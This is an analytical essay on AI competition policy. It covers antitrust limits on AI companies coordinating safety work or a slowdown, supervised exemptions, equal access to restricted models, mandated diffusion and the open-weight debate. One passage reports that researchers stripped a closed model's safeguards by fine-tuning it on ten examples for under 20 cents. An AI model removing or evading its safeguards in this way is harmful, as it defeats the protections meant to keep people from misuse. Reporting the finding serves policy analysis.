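Amodei's September plan had a legal problem that his November plan mostly avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification, and for others they weigh the benefits against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that judges might put an agreement to slow down AI in the first group, as a plain restriction on output. Judges would be much more likely to accept companies funding safety research together while each kept to its own timetable.

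David Lawrence, a lawyer and former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that legitimate cooperation requires.

What the companies wanted permission for isn't entirely clear. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and didn't need one. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Those requests need different answers:

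| What competitors would do | Position under existing law | Danger to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about attackers and flaws | Probably legal | Small, if they leave out prices, customers and plans |
| Test models together | Probably legal if safety requires it | They might use the tests to exclude a rival |
| Agree how fast to train or when to release | Possibly illegal | They stop competing on the product itself |

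The first row is based on a 2014 statement by antitrust officials about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model, but one that doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

Officials were unsympathetic to anything broader. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Lina Khan, his predecessor, thought existing law was enough. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules while protected by a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and discussed how companies could hold safety talks until Washington provided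 real leadership.

Calling this a "ruse" is another claim about motive. But if safety talks are already legal, the companies have to explain what else they need an exemption for. They need it for the slowdown itself. One leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. Official guidance wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it can't create an exemption or stop private parties from suing.

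Talks between competitors about safety can also make products less safe. Several carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could agree that none of them would install an expensive safeguard. An exemption should therefore cover agreements to add a safeguard or wait for one, but never an agreement to leave one out.

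The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, would ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. A deliberate slowdown holds back innovation, so the test can't show whether the danger justifies the slowdown. A legislature should decide that. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

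If Congress won't act, a supervised exemption from antitrust law is the next best choice. During Covid, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Officials have to approve and supervise such an agreement, and it expires after five years unless they renew it. For AI, a six-month limit would be safer. Officials could attend every meeting, publish a summary, and invite smaller developers so that the largest three don't negotiate alone.

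### Equal terms for restricted models

Companies that offer a restricted model could publish what they require of users, what they charge and how quickly they decide on applications. Two security firms that meet the requirements would get access on the same day and at the same price, and a rejected applicant would get a written reason.

A company can offer equal terms without admitting everyone, and a longer access list still gives attackers more accounts to steal. A developer that has to keep the list short could let its partners use the model to repair their own software immediately, but stop them from building it into products they sell until their competitors also have access. This would preserve most of the defenders' head start while removing most of the partners' sales advantage. Security firms' customers would have to wait for better products, so the delay should be short.

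The developer also shouldn't make the final decision on who qualifies, because applicants may be its customers, investors or competitors. An independent body could apply the published terms without a copy of the model. But delays at that body could use up the head start, and politicians who controlled it could reward their friends. The developer would still need to be able to close a suspicious account immediately, and the independent body would review that decision within, say, three days.

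Interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together, would help customers who feel tied to one seller. If the hospital in the earlier example could export its security records and rules in a standard format, switching might cost $30,000 instead of $300,000. Its supplier could then charge only about $110,000 a year before a rival became cheaper. Interoperability adds little to the risk of misuse, although an attacker banned by one company could also switch to another more easily. Companies can already warn one another about such attackers under the 2014 approach.

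Public research computing would let universities and auditors test models without asking a developer for help. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A government can afford that, but frontier models take far more computing, and matching them would require an enormous budget. Public machines would do more to keep independent experts in the field than to create a new competitor. They would add little to the risk of misuse if their operators checked who was using them and looked into unusually large jobs.

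### Making knowledge spread

In *Balance of power* (2025), Buterin gives a more general explanation of how leads become permanent. He argues that size makes it easier to grow, but that large organisations used to be held back because they were clumsy and because their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Automation may now make them less clumsy, and companies can sell the use of a product without letting anyone see how it works. Buterin therefore wants governments to "mandate more diffusion", which means making knowledge and technology spread.

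The spread of knowledge could keep a rival relevant even if the leader stays ahead. Suppose that a leader has twice the resources of its rival and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rival grows by 20 per cent. After ten years the leader has about 4.5 times as much. But if enough knowledge spreads for the rival to make up 10 per cent of the remaining gap each year, the ratio settles at about 1.7, or at about 2.5 if the rival makes up only 5 per cent.

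Buterin's examples include the European rule that phones must use the same charging socket, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax that would fall as a company shared more of its technology. He likes what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, making a product that works with another company's product without that company's permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

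Whether diffusion is safe depends on what spreads. A common format for security records wouldn't help attackers, but an engineer who takes a cheap method of training hacking models to a new employer could eventually enable more people to do harm. Buterin relies on the defensive technologies of d/acc to make a world with many strong actors safe. Until those defences exist, governments could require companies to share interfaces, records and safety methods, but exempt dangerous capabilities. A tax on secrecy would need the same exemption, or it would give companies a financial reason to publish their most dangerous models.

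### The open-weight paradox

Publishing a model's parameters does the most to break a monopoly, because people can then use the model without the developer's consent. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models may also make the world less safe. If people can't get a capable model legally under reasonable supervision, some will use unofficial copies, foreign services or smuggled chips, and nobody will be able to monitor their use.

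He is especially concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, according to research he cites, and 30 of them have regions with the chips AI usually needs. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. A country that can't train its own model can adapt a downloaded one. Without that option, it may have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company that can end the service.

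Restrictions also don't solve the problem that safeguards can be removed. Anyone who can retrain a model on new examples can weaken its safeguards, and researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Gomes therefore wants controls in the hardware. Chips would record large training runs or limit unapproved ones, and an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system.

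His case about dependence is strong, but his evidence that restriction moves dangerous activity out of sight is weaker. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools, but office workers using a chatbot against company policy are little evidence of how criminals would behave. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, at most about half of what a frontier training run needs. Smuggling on that scale suggests that the controls can be evaded, but they may still keep most buyers from getting enough chips.

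Chip controls would also come too late for models that already run on ordinary computers, and they could give governments the kind of power over individual users that Buterin's design tries to avoid. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are problems for his plan.

The strongest objection to open release is that nobody can recall the parameters. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it if its safeguards fail, but an open-weight developer can only publish a safer version and hope that attackers use it. Suppose that each released model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious danger that testers missed. If developers release four a year for five years, the chance that at least one does is:

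1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

A delay would lower this risk. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, publishing a closed model after a year will usually give attackers little they can't already download. But the lag seems to be longer for the hardest hacking tasks, so the date alone is a poor test of whether a model is safe to publish. An independent laboratory could check each dangerous ability separately, and the developer would publish the model only once open models matched it on all of them. The year would also give researchers time to find dangers that the first testers missed.

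Such a rule would do little about the leading company's newest model, which gives it the most power, but it would let hospitals, small firms and countries move to a slightly older model if the company raised its prices or cut them off. Governments have also broken up monopolies before, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. Too much caution may therefore be easier to correct than a dangerous release, but only while the government is still stronger than the company.
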